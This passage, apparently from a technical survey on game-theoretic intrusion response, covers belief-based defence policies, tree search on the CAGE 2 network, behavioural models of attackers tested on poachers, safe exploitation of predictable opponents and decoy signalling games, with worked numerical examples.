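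The defender can include the attacker's strategy when it updates its belief. If the attacker uses the loud technique half the time, an alert during an intrusion has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.475, and three alerts raise the defender's belief in an intrusion to 52%. But the attacker chooses how often to use the loud technique, and will use it less if the defender reacts strongly to noise. The right belief therefore depends on the attacker's strategy, which depends on how the defender acts on its beliefs.

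### From one decision-maker to a game

If the attacker's behaviour is fixed, the defender faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is the Markov decision process that Kouam and Rass's attacker solves, except that the decision-maker receives observations instead of seeing the state. The belief summarises everything useful in the history of actions and observations, so the problem becomes one of choosing an action for each belief. The best achievable value satisfies

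V(b) = maximum over actions a of [r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b after a and o)],

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and the sum averages over what the defender might observe next. The value of any fixed plan is a straight line in the belief, because it is an average over the possible states. V is the highest of these lines at each point, which makes it a convex curve.

A partially observable stochastic game adds a second player, who also changes the state and has its own observations. When both sides lack information, the defender has to consider what the attacker has seen, what the attacker thinks the defender has seen, and so on. Many questions about such games are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to answer them.

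The one-sided version avoids the regress by hiding the state only from the defender. The attacker sees the state, the defender's alerts and both sides' past moves, and lacks only the defender's current move. It can therefore calculate the defender's belief exactly. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) defines the value of a policy for the partially informed player as its expected reward against the worst-case opponent policy. Real intruders rarely see the defender's alerts, but a defence that holds up against an attacker with all this information does at least as well against one who sees less. However, the defender may be more cautious than it needs to be.

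To update its belief in the game, the defender averages over the attacker's possible moves in each state, weighted by their probability under the attacker's strategy. *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Zheng, Jung and Lin, 2021) examines what changes when moves are public. A visible action then reveals some of what the player who took it knows, and the opponent can use that information in later stages.

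### Heuristic search value iteration

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) presented the first general algorithm guaranteed to approximate optimal strategies in one-sided games. The algorithm adapts a method that Smith and Simmons published in 2004 for POMDPs. It aims to approximate the value of the game at the starting belief without computing it for every belief.

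1. The algorithm starts with a lower and an upper bound on the value at every belief. The lower bound is what the defender would get by acting at random against an attacker who plays a best response. The upper bound is what it would get if it could see everything.
2. At the starting belief, the algorithm solves a game that lasts one move. Each side picks a mixed strategy, and the payoff is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the belief that follows, taken from one of the bounds.
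3. Each combination of a defender action and an observation leads to a new belief. The algorithm moves to the one where the gap between the bounds most exceeds the tolerated error, after weighting by the chance of getting there, and solves a one-move game there too. The tolerance grows with depth because later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, an error of 10 forty-five moves ahead is worth about 1 today.
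4. When every possible next belief is within its tolerance, the algorithm works back along the path. At each belief, it uses the solution of the one-move game to raise the lower bound and reduce the upper one.
5. It repeats the whole process until the bounds at the starting belief are close enough, which in the experiments meant within 1 point on a scale of 100.

An opponent makes it harder to prove that the algorithm ends, because the next belief depends on the attacker's strategy. A slight change of strategy could always lead to a new belief very close to one the algorithm has already settled. Horák and colleagues use the fact that the value cannot change too steeply between neighbouring beliefs. Settling one belief therefore settles a small region around it, and only finitely many such regions fit into the space of beliefs.

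The algorithm was tested on games played on graphs. A game in which two pursuers chase an evader took 9 seconds to solve on a 3 × 3 grid and three and a half hours on a 3 × 6 grid. In a game where patrols guard checkpoint zones against an intruder, the largest case had 4,656 states and took at most 27 minutes. A case with 964 states and fewer patrols took three and a half hours, because one patrol per zone is harder to coordinate. In patrolling games where an attack takes four moves, the algorithm solved 60% of the 13-location cases within ten hours.

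Computer networks are much larger. Each of CAGE 2's 13 hosts can be unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised or fully controlled. That alone gives 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, combinations, and a belief assigns a probability to each one. The number of possible beliefs and attacker strategies grows even faster. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the method to games where both sides lack information, which are harder to solve. Researchers therefore usually shrink the game before applying game theory to intrusion response.

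### Acting once the belief passes a threshold

Hammar and Stadler simplify the problem by reducing the defender's decision to one of timing. In their 2021 model, the defender has a few responses in a fixed order: revoke user certificates, block addresses flagged by the intrusion detector, and finally block the gateway, which shuts out the intruder and all the customers. Every 30 seconds it either takes the next response or waits. This is an optimal stopping problem, like deciding when to sell an asset whose price keeps changing.

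The version with a single response shows why the best policy is a threshold. An intrusion begins with probability 1% at each step. The defender earns 1 for each step of normal service, loses a net 9 for each step it waits during an intrusion, and earns 12.5 for responding during one. A response ends the episode and earns nothing if made too early. If the defender believes with probability b that an intrusion is under way, the expected value of responding is therefore 12.5b, a straight line. The best achievable value V(b) is convex and never falls below this line, since the defender can always respond, so the two can be equal only on a single interval. That interval includes b = 1, where waiting would only lose 9 a step. It therefore runs from some value α up to 1, and the defender should respond whenever its belief is at least α.

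The payoffs imply that α is at most 93%. A false alarm loses about 112.5 points, made up of 100 expected steps of service and the later reward of 12.5, while each step of delay during an intrusion loses 9. Even if the defender were sure to learn the truth at the next step, it should respond now once 9b exceeds 112.5(1 − b), which happens at that belief. Without that certainty, waiting is worth less, so α can be no higher. A defender that considered only the current step's rewards, 12.5b for responding and 1 − 10b for waiting, would respond at a belief of 4%.

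Hammar and Stadler prove that when the defender has several responses, each has its own threshold, if higher alert counts always point more strongly to an intrusion. The threshold is lowest for the first response and highest for blocking the gateway. Training then has to find three thresholds instead of a whole policy. Their algorithm shifts the thresholds in random directions, runs one simulated episode with those shifts and one with the opposite shifts, and moves the thresholds towards whichever scored better.

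The simulator drew its alerts from 21,000 steps of measurements on the testbed, and the researchers also ran the learned policies on the testbed. The policies prevented almost every intrusion and seldom used up their responses before an intrusion began. They scored far better than both Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, and a rule that responds to any alert. They did less well against the two quieter attackers, and acted too early more often against them. Each testbed evaluation ran for only five episodes, compared with 500 in simulation. The POMDP version of heuristic search value iteration did not converge in the time allowed because the defender observed three counters, even though the hidden state had only two possible values.

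The attackers in that study followed scripts. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) turn the problem into a one-sided game, in which the attacker decides when to start and abandon the intrusion and knows the defender's belief. The defender's belief update now uses the probability that this attacker would start an intrusion at the current belief, instead of a fixed 1% chance. The defender's best response is still a set of belief thresholds, now for seven defensive actions. The attacker's best response also has thresholds. It starts the intrusion only when the defender is unlikely to act and withdraws when the defender is likely to act.

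The researchers used fictitious self-play to find an equilibrium. In each round, each side learns the best thresholds against the other's current strategy, then plays a random mixture of all the best responses it has learned so far. The exploitability of the strategies fell close to zero within about 100 rounds. As the attacker adapted, the learned defender improved, while Snort and the rule that responds to any alert did worse. On average, an intrusion lasted two steps against the learned defender and three against Snort. Intrusions ended almost immediately against the any-alert rule, but only because that rule had usually used every response, including blocking the gateway, before the attacker moved. The learned defender blocked the most attack traffic, and slightly more customer traffic than Snort.

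The solution also shows that the attacker does best when the defender's belief is around 25%, where the defender's expected reward is lowest. At 50% the defender would be more uncertain, but it would also be close to using up its responses before the attacker could benefit.

The attacker can choose only its timing. Once inside, it draws its commands at random from a list, so it cannot pick the quiet ones. The defender cannot change the order of its responses. The researchers did not try the strategies on a live network, for safety reasons. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) describes CSLE, an open-source platform that applies the same cycle of emulation and simulation to other security problems.

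### Planning from the current belief

A defender that must also decide which machine to treat cannot reduce its policy to a few thresholds. It can plan only from its current belief when it has to act, which avoids computing a policy for every belief.

The first difficulty is representing the belief when there are billions of states. A particle filter approximates it with a sample of possible states, called particles. Suppose the filter uses 1,000 particles for the single machine and 10 are compromised. After an alert, each compromised particle gets weight 0.8 and each clean one 0.1, for totals of 8 and 99. The filter then draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to the weights, and about 75 of them are compromised, which matches the exact answer of 7%. A small sample can miss rare states altogether. With 50 particles, there is a 61% chance that none is compromised at the start, and then no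 number of alerts can raise the belief until the simulation compromises one.

Rollout then evaluates each available action by simulation. Each run draws a state from the belief, takes the action, and follows a simple base policy for the remaining steps. The agent takes the action with the best average result over many runs and repeats the procedure at the next step.

Suppose a server has a 12% chance of being compromised and ten turns remain. As in CAGE 2, the defender loses 1 point for each turn an intruder is on the server and 1 point for restoring it. Assume that the base policy is to do nothing and that the intruder does not return after a restore. Waiting then loses 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 points on average and restoring loses 1, so rollout restores. With ten turns left, rollout follows the sensible rule of restoring whenever the probability of compromise exceeds 10%, even though its base policy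 never restores.

Tree search does better here because it accounts for what the defender might learn. Suppose the defender waits one turn and looks at the sensor again. The wait adds an average loss of 0.12. With probability 0.184 there is an alert, the belief jumps to 52%, and the defender restores the server, for a loss of 1. Otherwise the belief falls to 3%, and leaving the server alone for the last nine turns adds an average loss of 0.26. The total is 0.12 + 0.184 × 1 + 0.816 × 0.26, or about 0.52, roughly half the loss from restoring at once.

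A full tree of actions and observations grows too fast to build, so Monte Carlo tree search expands it selectively. Each simulation goes down the tree, choosing at each point the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + c √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c sets how strongly it favours actions it has tried less often. On reaching the edge of the tree, the simulation adds a branch, finishes with a rollout and updates the averages along its path.

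### A causal tree search for CAGE 2

Hammar, Dhir and Stadler apply this method to the CAGE 2 network in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024). They wrote out the simulator's source code as a structural causal model, which lists the variables and the function that determines each one from the others. The model shows which defender actions can affect the score. For example, analysing a host on the last turn cannot affect it, because the defender has no later turn in which to use the result.

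Working out the full set of actions worth considering is at least as hard as solving the original problem. The researchers instead examine two time steps of the model and assume that a base policy takes over afterwards. The resulting rules exclude starting a decoy that is already running, cleaning a host believed safe, and analysing or setting decoys on a host believed compromised. This pruning shrinks the search tree by 90–95%. The resulting method, C-POMCP, needs a simulator but no training. The researchers prove that passive observation alone cannot reveal what the defender's actions would achieve, since two systems can produce the same observations but respond differently to the same action.

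They compared C-POMCP with Cardiff's trained policy and with the same tree search without pruning. The scores are averages over episodes of 100 turns, and 0 is perfect. Both searches had 30 seconds per turn.

| Defender | B_line | Meander | One of the two at random | B_line, shuffled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff's trained policy | −13.69 | −17.16 | −15.28 | −429 |
| Tree search without pruning | −29.51 | −44.27 | −36.89 | −29.51 |
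| C-POMCP | −13.32 | −16.05 | −14.68 | −13.32 |

On the standard network, C-POMCP slightly outperforms Cardiff's policy, but the researchers used only three random seeds and acknowledge that not all the differences are statistically significant. The main effect on that network is that pruning more than halves the losses of plain tree search. C-POMCP also does better with more time per turn, scoring −17.42 against B_line with one second and −13.23 with five. Cardiff's policy took 2,000 minutes to train but decides in a ten-thousandth of a second.

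The gap is largest on the shuffled network, where the layout of the user and enterprise zones changes every episode. Cardiff's policy had learned one layout, and its performance collapsed. Both tree searches have exactly the same scores and spread across seeds as on the fixed network. Hammar and colleagues explain that changes inside a zone do not affect these methods. The identical figures suggest that the comparison tests this property of the model more than it tests how the methods perform in fresh runs on new networks.

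The paper proves that C-POMCP's choices converge to the optimal ones as the number of particles and the search time grow without limit, provided that the pruning is exact. Optimal choices are those with the highest expected score in the model, which includes the attacker's strategy, drawn from a fixed set of scripts. The simulated intruder in the search therefore behaves like the real one, so the belief update uses the right probabilities. This makes C-POMCP a best response to those scripts, but the proof does not limit how much an attacker who studied C-POMCP could gain. All the test scenarios used the B_line or Meander script, whereas the attacker that Potteiger and colleagues trained specifically against Cardiff's policy did far better than either script.

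Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) object that the causal search is specific to CAGE 2 and offer a more general method in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*. They group states by a few features, such as whether any machine in a zone is compromised, and round the beliefs to a grid. If each of twelve machines in three zones is either compromised or not, the network has 4,096 states but only eight combinations of features. With probabilities in steps of a quarter, the agent has 330 beliefs to plan for instead of about 12 trillion. It solves this coarse problem in advance and uses the solution as the base policy for rollout. When the network changes, the agent needs an updated model but no new training, and the adjustment takes seconds. The researchers report state-of-the-art results on CAGE 2 and also ran the method on a testbed.

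This method also assumes that the attacker's strategy is fixed, and the paper does not cover attackers who respond to the defence. If the intruder changes tactics, rollout can adapt once the model includes the new tactics. The agent must still identify them, either by inferring the type of attacker from its behaviour or by correcting a wrong model during the attack.

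## Modelling an attacker whose goals and skill are unknown

In the two-server game, the defender did best by watching the first server a quarter of the time against the thief and five eighths of the time against the saboteur. There the defender knew which attacker it faced, but a real defender has to act before it knows. It can assign probabilities to a list of possible attackers, choose a defence that limits the damage whoever attacks, or predict the attacker's choices from data on the mistakes people make.

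### A probability for each type of attacker

In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to treat ignorance about an opponent as chance. In his games of incomplete information, chance first draws a player's type from a list. Everyone knows the probabilities, but only that player learns the result. The type determines the player's payoffs and knowledge. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, applies the idea to security, where a type can represent an intruder's expertise, threat level or habits of mind, and the defender revises its beliefs about the type as it observes the intruder's actions.

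If the defender also commits to its strategy first, the result is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the model behind the airport program ARMOR. Each type observes the defender's mixture and plays its own best response, and the defender minimises its loss averaged over the types. Let s be the probability that the intruder is the saboteur. If the defender watches the first server with a probability p between 1/4 and 5/8, the thief strikes the second server and the saboteur strikes the first, so the average loss is

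(1 − s) × 3p + s × 5(1 − p) = 5s + (3 − 8s)p.

Outside that range both types strike the same server, and the defender does no better. Within it, the loss rises with p when s is below 3/8 and falls with p when s is above 3/8. The defender should therefore watch the first server 1/4 of the time if it thinks the chance of a saboteur is below 3/8, and 5/8 of the time otherwise. At s = 20% the average loss is 1.35. If the defender knew the attacker's type in advance, the average loss would be 0.975, which is 0.375 less per attack.

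A wrong prior leaves the defender worse off. If the defender relies on its 20% estimate and the saboteur comes, it loses 3.75. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of attacker types. The simplest method merges the types into one attacker whose plan lists a reply for each type. Five types with ten targets each give 100,000 such plans, and each plan needs its own linear programme. ARMOR's solver avoids this merger.

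### Defending without probabilities

A defender who has no basis for a prior can choose the mixture whose worst loss is smallest. In this game that is the equilibrium mixture of 5/8, which loses 1.875 against every type of attacker. If most intruders are thieves, this minimax defence loses much more than necessary, because a defender can limit the loss against a thief to 0.75.

Minimax regret compares each defence's loss with the lowest loss the defender could have achieved had it known the attacker's type, which is 0.75 against the thief and 1.875 against the saboteur. The regret is therefore 3p − 0.75 against the thief and 5(1 − p) − 1.875 against the saboteur. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 31/64, or about 0.48.

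| Watches the first server | Loss to the thief | Loss to the saboteur | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time (best against the thief) | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.875 |
| 48% (minimax regret) | 1.45 | 2.58 | 0.70 |
| 62.5% (minimax loss) | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.125 |

Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but it depends on the list of attacker types, so adding a type can change the answer. The minimax loss here stays the same whatever types are listed, because the damage depends only on which server the intruder strikes.

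Other methods fall between a full model of the attacker and pure caution. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) assumes that the opponent is rational with a set probability and otherwise does whatever hurts the defender most. MATCH, discussed in *Beyond Best Response*, limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from its best target, without predicting how the attacker will err. It can outperform behavioural models whose parameters are badly calibrated.

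### Attackers who make mistakes

The standard behavioural model is quantal response, which the Coast Guard's PROTECT used for its error-prone attacker. If Uⱼ is the attacker's expected payoff from target j, the attacker strikes j with probability

exp(λUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ).

The parameter λ represents the attacker's rationality. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows its choices approach a best response.

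Quantal response has its largest effect when the thief's options are tied. When the defender watches the first server a quarter of the time, the thief expects 1.5 from either server. The Stackelberg calculation assumes that the thief will pick the second, so the defender loses 0.75. A quantal thief picks each server half the time, whatever the value of λ, and the defender loses 2.25 on average. At λ = 1 the defender does best to watch the first server about 45% of the time, which reduces the loss to 1.59. Against a perfectly rational thief, the defender would lose 1.35 with the same strategy.

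*Beyond Best Response* tests this kind of planning on decoy placement in two networks with real published vulnerabilities. Planning for a quantal attacker, who is more likely to choose better options but sometimes errs, beat the Stackelberg plan by 46% to 175% across 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker, and across 25 sets of game parameters. Most of the gain came from ties between interchangeable machines, such as three servers with the same flaw. The attackers were simulated, so the results show how much such errors would matter to a defender, but not whether real intruders make them.

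The hardest attacker to defend against was a partly rational one, and the same is true in the small game. When the defender plays its best mixed strategy against each thief, it loses 1.5 to a random thief, 1.86 to one with λ = 0.25, 1.59 to one with λ = 1 and 0.75 to a perfectly rational one. The defender can easily steer a perfectly rational thief towards the less valuable server, and it can guard the more valuable server against a random thief. A partly rational thief responds to the guard, but not reliably.

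People also judge a target by more than its expected payoff. The subjective-utility variant, known as SUQR, which *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) surveys, replaces λU with a weighted sum of what the attacker can see. In the form that *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) gives, the probability of striking target t is proportional to

exp(w₁xₜ + w₂Rₜ + w₃Pₜ),

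where x is the chance that the target is guarded, R the reward for success and P the penalty for failure. Researchers estimate the weights from past choices. Suppose the thief has w₁ = −8 and w₂ = 0.5 and faces no penalty. With the first server watched a quarter of the time, the scores are −1 for the first server and −3 for the second, so this thief strikes the first 88% of the time. It wants the same things as before but dreads the guard, and the defender's loss rises to 3.39.

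Both formulas describe settled habits, whereas people learn from each attempt. Cleotilde Gonzalez, Christian Lebiere and a colleague proposed instance-based learning theory in 2003 to model this. A person stores each experience as an instance, made up of the situation, the choice and the outcome, and values an option by blending the outcomes that come to mind:

V = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where xᵢ is a remembered outcome and wᵢ is larger for recent and similar experiences. Suppose each weight is one over the memory's age in nights. The thief took 6 from the second server four nights ago and failed there last night, so the second server is now worth (6 × 1/4 + 0 × 1) / 1.25 = 1.2 to it. It took 2 from the first server three nights ago, which still counts as 2, so it strikes the first server, although its plain average from the second is 3. Edward Cranford has worked with Gonzalez and Lebiere on models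 of this kind that follow individual attackers in laboratory games. The difficulty in a live network is that the defender sees only the attempts made against itself, and the intruder may have learned most of its habits elsewhere.

### Testing predictions on poachers

Behavioural models have been field-tested most thoroughly against poachers who catch animals with snares. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) predicts where poachers will place snares and plans ranger patrols. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that early versions of PAWS scored each square kilometre of a park by a subjective utility, based on features such as animal density, slope and past patrols. These versions were only partly successful on data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. The data contained few attacks for the size of the park, and rangers may have missed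 snares in squares where none were recorded. Later versions used an ensemble of machine-learning classifiers, each trained for a different level of patrol effort, and predicted attacks better.

In a first test, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas that the model had marked as hotspots. They found three sets of snares, more than in 91% of earlier months. In a later eight-month test across 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked where the model predicted a high threat as where it predicted a low one.

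*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports a stricter test in two more parks, Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok in Cambodia. The researchers chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, sorted them by predicted risk, and did not tell the rangers how each area was rated. The table gives the number of square-kilometre cells the rangers patrolled and the number where they found poaching.

| Field test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
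|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The differences are statistically significant in both parks, but the Cambodian evidence is stronger. In Murchison Falls, rangers walked further in the high-risk cells. In the first trial they covered about 4 kilometres per high-risk cell and 1.3 per low-risk cell, and they found more per kilometre in the low-risk cells. In Srepok, rangers put similar effort into each group and found nothing in the low-risk areas. They also removed over a thousand snares in a month, compared with a typical two or three hundred. The snare total is weaker evidence, because the sanctuary had more than doubled its ranger force in two years.

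These trials tested predictions of where poachers strike. PAWS also plans patrols with a game in which each poacher responds to the patrol effort in their own cell, and the planner discounts predictions that the model is unsure of. Allowing for this uncertainty improved detection by 30% on average, but the researchers computed that figure by scoring the plans with their own model. The trials did not test whether poachers would move once patrols followed the predictions.

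### Learning about an intruder from alerts

Network defenders can learn about attackers from alerts, as the rangers learned about poachers from snares. *Learning About the Adversary* (Nadeem, Verwer and Yang, 2023) describes three systems that use alerts to model the attacker. All three start with intent recognition, which here means labelling each alert with the likely purpose of the action behind it, such as scanning, gaining administrator rights or stealing data.

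One of the systems, SAGE, draws attack graphs from the alerts alone. It groups alerts that probably came from one action into an episode, puts the episodes between each attacker and victim in order, and splits them into separate attempts. From these sequences it learns an automaton, a diagram of states with the probability of moving from one to the next, and it merges two states when the episodes before and after them are similar. It reads each sequence from the end, where the rare and serious alerts are, to keep alerts that a method based only on frequent patterns would discard as noise. It then draws one graph for each objective that attackers reached on each machine.

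SAGE reduced 330,270 alerts from six teams in a student penetration-testing contest to 93 graphs. Attackers who returned to an objective took a shorter route 84.5% of the time, which suggests that a defender should expect less warning when an attacker returns. Identical graphs on several machines suggested that the attacks were scripted. SAGE's graphs include only the routes that attackers took and that raised alerts, unlike the attack graphs that Kouam and Rass used, which include every route that known vulnerabilities allow.

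HeAT works backwards from one critical alert. Analysts score earlier episodes from 0 to 3 for how much they contributed to such an alert, and a model learns to predict those scores. When HeAT analysed attacks on one old flaw, it linked 144 episodes to a novice running scripts who tried many machines at regular intervals, and 19 to a patient attacker who stayed with a single target. ASSERT processes a continuous stream of alerts and creates a new attack model when new alerts do not resemble any existing one. Over a month at a working security centre, it reduced tens of millions of alerts to between 20 and 25 models.

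These summaries help a decision procedure when they change its belief about the attacker's type. Suppose saboteurs disable backups in half of their intrusions and thieves in 5%. Seeing backups disabled then multiplies the odds that the attacker is a saboteur by 10, which raises the probability from the earlier 20% to 71%. That is above the 37.5% threshold, so the defender should switch to watching the first server five eighths of the time. The update is only as accurate as the two frequencies, and a thief who knows them can disable backups to look like a saboteur.

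### Inferring biases with language models

Some recent projects try to infer how the attacker thinks as well as what it wants. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, had 61 people with hacking skills attack a simulated business network for two days each. A language model translates intrusion alerts into standard attack techniques, and a second program uses these to estimate how strongly the attacker shows each of five biases, including loss aversion and the sunk-cost fallacy. The score for base-rate neglect rises when the attacker repeats an action that has just worked or drops one that has just failed. A sensible attacker would often do the same, so the score cannot separate bias from competence. Beltz and colleagues acknowledge this problem for another of the five biases, where targeting an account with "admin" in its name may be sensible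 because such accounts often do have administrator rights.

Translating logs into ATT&CK tactics works better than inferring an attacker's psychology. *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (Hans, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model only the encrypted-traffic logs from these experiments. The tactics it identified were usually correct, but it missed many. Detection rates exceeded 90% for early activity that crosses the network, and fell sharply for what attackers did inside a machine. The study scored the model against another language model's reading of the attackers' own notes, so the results measure agreement between two automated readings.

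There is little evidence that attackers' notes and actions reveal stable traits. In *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis*, Hans, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had a language model read 17 attackers' notes and count their use of persistence techniques, which keep access to a machine open. Attackers who called themselves less inclined to take risks tended to use more of these techniques (correlation −0.43, p = 0.065), but a regression on several traits was not significant overall. In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) looked for a dislike of unknown odds in 1,583 actions by 29 attackers. Their model gave a probability above one half for 15% of the actions, while an existing model of loss aversion never did. These higher probabilities don't show that the new model is more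 accurate, because nobody knew the attackers' true traits. Carney and colleagues call the work preliminary and say that a real test needs a defender that acts on the inferences and checks whether the attacker responds as predicted.

### Exploiting a predictable attacker safely

Once the defender has a model, it has to decide how far to rely on it. Suppose the evidence suggests that the attacker strikes the first server 80% of the time. If the defender watches that server with probability p, it expects to lose

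0.8 × 5(1 − p) + 0.2 × 3p = 4 − 3.4p.

At p = 5/8 this is 1.875, the equilibrium loss. Each 0.1 increase in the probability of watching the first server reduces the loss by 0.34 if the model is right. If the attacker adapts and strikes the second server instead, the loss is 3p, so each 0.1 increase raises it by up to 0.30. A defender who always watches the first server loses 0.6 against the predicted attacker and 3 against one who has adapted.

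Both effects are proportional to the shift, so a defender who minimises its average loss has no reason to shift only partway. It should watch the first server all the time if it thinks the model more than 47% likely to hold, and otherwise stay at equilibrium. An attacker playing the equilibrium would have less than a 1% chance of striking the first server eight or more times in ten, so eight strikes in ten are good evidence of past behaviour. But whether the model holds also depends on what the attacker will do once the guard moves, and the strikes are little evidence of that.

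Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, asked when a player in a repeated zero-sum game can exploit an opponent and still do at least as well, on average, as at equilibrium. The answer depends on gifts, which are moves that lose the opponent something even against the equilibrium strategy. The two-server game has none, since the equilibrium defender loses 1.875 whichever server the attacker strikes, so any departure from equilibrium risks a larger loss. Suppose there is also a third server, worth 1, whose value is too low for the equilibrium defender to guard it. An attacker who strikes it causes a loss of 1 and so gives the defender 0.875, which the defender can risk later. Raising p from 0.625 to 0.917 for one night exposes the defender to a loss of 2.75. Even if the attacker anticipates this, the total loss over the two nights is 3.75, the same as for two nights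 at equilibrium. An attacker who makes a deliberate mistake to mislead the defender can therefore win back no more than the mistake gave away.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, let the agent spend a fixed budget of exploitability without waiting for gifts. Their method, tested on small poker games and Liar's Dice, has four steps:

1. The agent counts the opponent's actions and puts a confidence interval around each frequency. It treats a habit as real only when the whole interval lies clear of the equilibrium frequency.
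2. It models the opponent by the edge of the interval nearest to equilibrium. If the interval for strikes on the first server ran from 55% to 95%, it would assume 55%, and each extra 0.1 of watching would promise a saving of only 0.14.
3. It computes a response to an opponent who follows this model with some probability and otherwise plays freely.
4. It calculates what a best-responding opponent could win from that exact strategy, and uses the strategy only if the result is within budget.

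A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's gain but cannot push its risk over the budget. Partial exploitation also offers a better trade-off between gain and risk in richer games than in the two-server game. Against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, trusting the model half the time captured 46% of the possible gain at 6% of the exploitability of a full best response. Over 24 opponents, the method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waited for strong evidence before exploiting. A cruder method, which randomly switched between equilibrium play and a full best response, exceeded the budget 13.6-fold. The check in the fourth step requires solving the whole game for the opponent's best reply, which is feasible for Leduc but not for a network the size of CAGE 2.

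### How far ahead to reason

An attacker who knows that the defender is modelling it can plan around the model, and the defender can plan around that. If there are two servers, a naive attacker strikes the more valuable one. A defender who expects this watches that server, so an attacker who expects that strikes the other. A defender who expects the switch watches the other server, which makes the more valuable one attractive again, and the cycle has no natural end.

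Level-k models assume that people reason only a limited number of steps ahead, whereas at a Nash equilibrium no player would gain from another step. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player responds best to level 0, and so on. In guessing experiments that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, most people's choices fitted one or two steps. A defender can use this by estimating how many attackers reason at each level. If 60% naively strike the first server and 40% expect it to be guarded and strike the second, always watching the first server loses 1.2 a night on average, against 1.875 at equilibrium. But if attackers all think one step further than the defender assumed, the defender loses 3 a night, and the attackers soon learn from their success to keep striking the second server.

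The case for equilibrium play is strongest when the game is zero-sum and the attacker can study the defence, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't rely on a model of the attacker that the attacker could corrupt. This protection doesn't extend beyond two-player zero-sum games, where *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) finds no compelling theoretical reason to keep playing a particular equilibrium. It argues that even in a zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent has played rock a thousand times in a row should play paper more often. The case is weaker still in large games, because the defender has only an approximate equilibrium, which is itself exploitable. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore uses the worst-case payoff of that approximate strategy as the minimum to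 guarantee.

Exploitation is worthwhile when attacks are frequent, do little damage individually and change slowly. A shop that suffers small thefts every week can learn the thieves' habits, collect gifts (gains from the thieves' mistakes) and survive a few wrong guesses. An airport that expects one attack in a decade has almost no data to build a model from, and may never receive any gifts that it could risk on exploitation.

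## Deceiving the attacker with decoys and changing configurations

A defender can also change what the attacker believes, usually with a decoy, or honeypot, which is a machine that looks as if it does real work but doesn't. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so any contact suggests an intruder, and exploring it wastes the intruder's time. A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a fake password that raises an alarm when somebody uses it. But attackers know that decoys exist and take this into account when choosing a target.

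Game theorists model this as a signalling game. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and chooses a message. The receiver revises its belief and acts. In the version by Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, the defender knows which machines are honeypots and can present each one, truthfully or not, as normal or as a honeypot. The attacker sees the presentation and either attacks or withdraws. An equilibrium here also requires the attacker's beliefs to follow from the defender's strategy by Bayes' rule. Such equilibria come in three kinds:

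- In a *separating* equilibrium, real machines and decoys send opposite messages, so the attacker learns which is which.
- In a *pooling* equilibrium, both send the same message, so the attacker has only the overall proportion of decoys to go on.
- In a *partially separating* equilibrium, both kinds mix their messages with different probabilities, so the message shifts the attacker's belief but leaves it uncertain.

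Pawlick and Zhu prove that their game has no separating equilibrium. If the defender labelled every machine honestly, the attacker would strike every real machine and skip every decoy, so the defender would gain by swapping the labels. Separating equilibria appear in some models where deception has a cost, according to the survey *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017).

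### How many decoys it takes

When every machine presents itself as real, decoys deter by their number. Suppose an attacker gains 4 from a real host and loses 6 on a decoy, because the decoy exposes its tools. If a share d of the hosts are decoys, an attack is worth

4(1 − d) − 6d = 4 − 10d

on average, so the attacker stays away once d exceeds 40%. The defender's payoff jumps at that point. In Pawlick and Zhu's own example, which has a similar threshold, the defender loses 10 for each compromised machine and gains 5 from watching an attack on a honeypot and 1 from a real machine left alone. Raising the share of honeypots from 40% to 41% changes its average payoff per machine from −4 to about 0.6.
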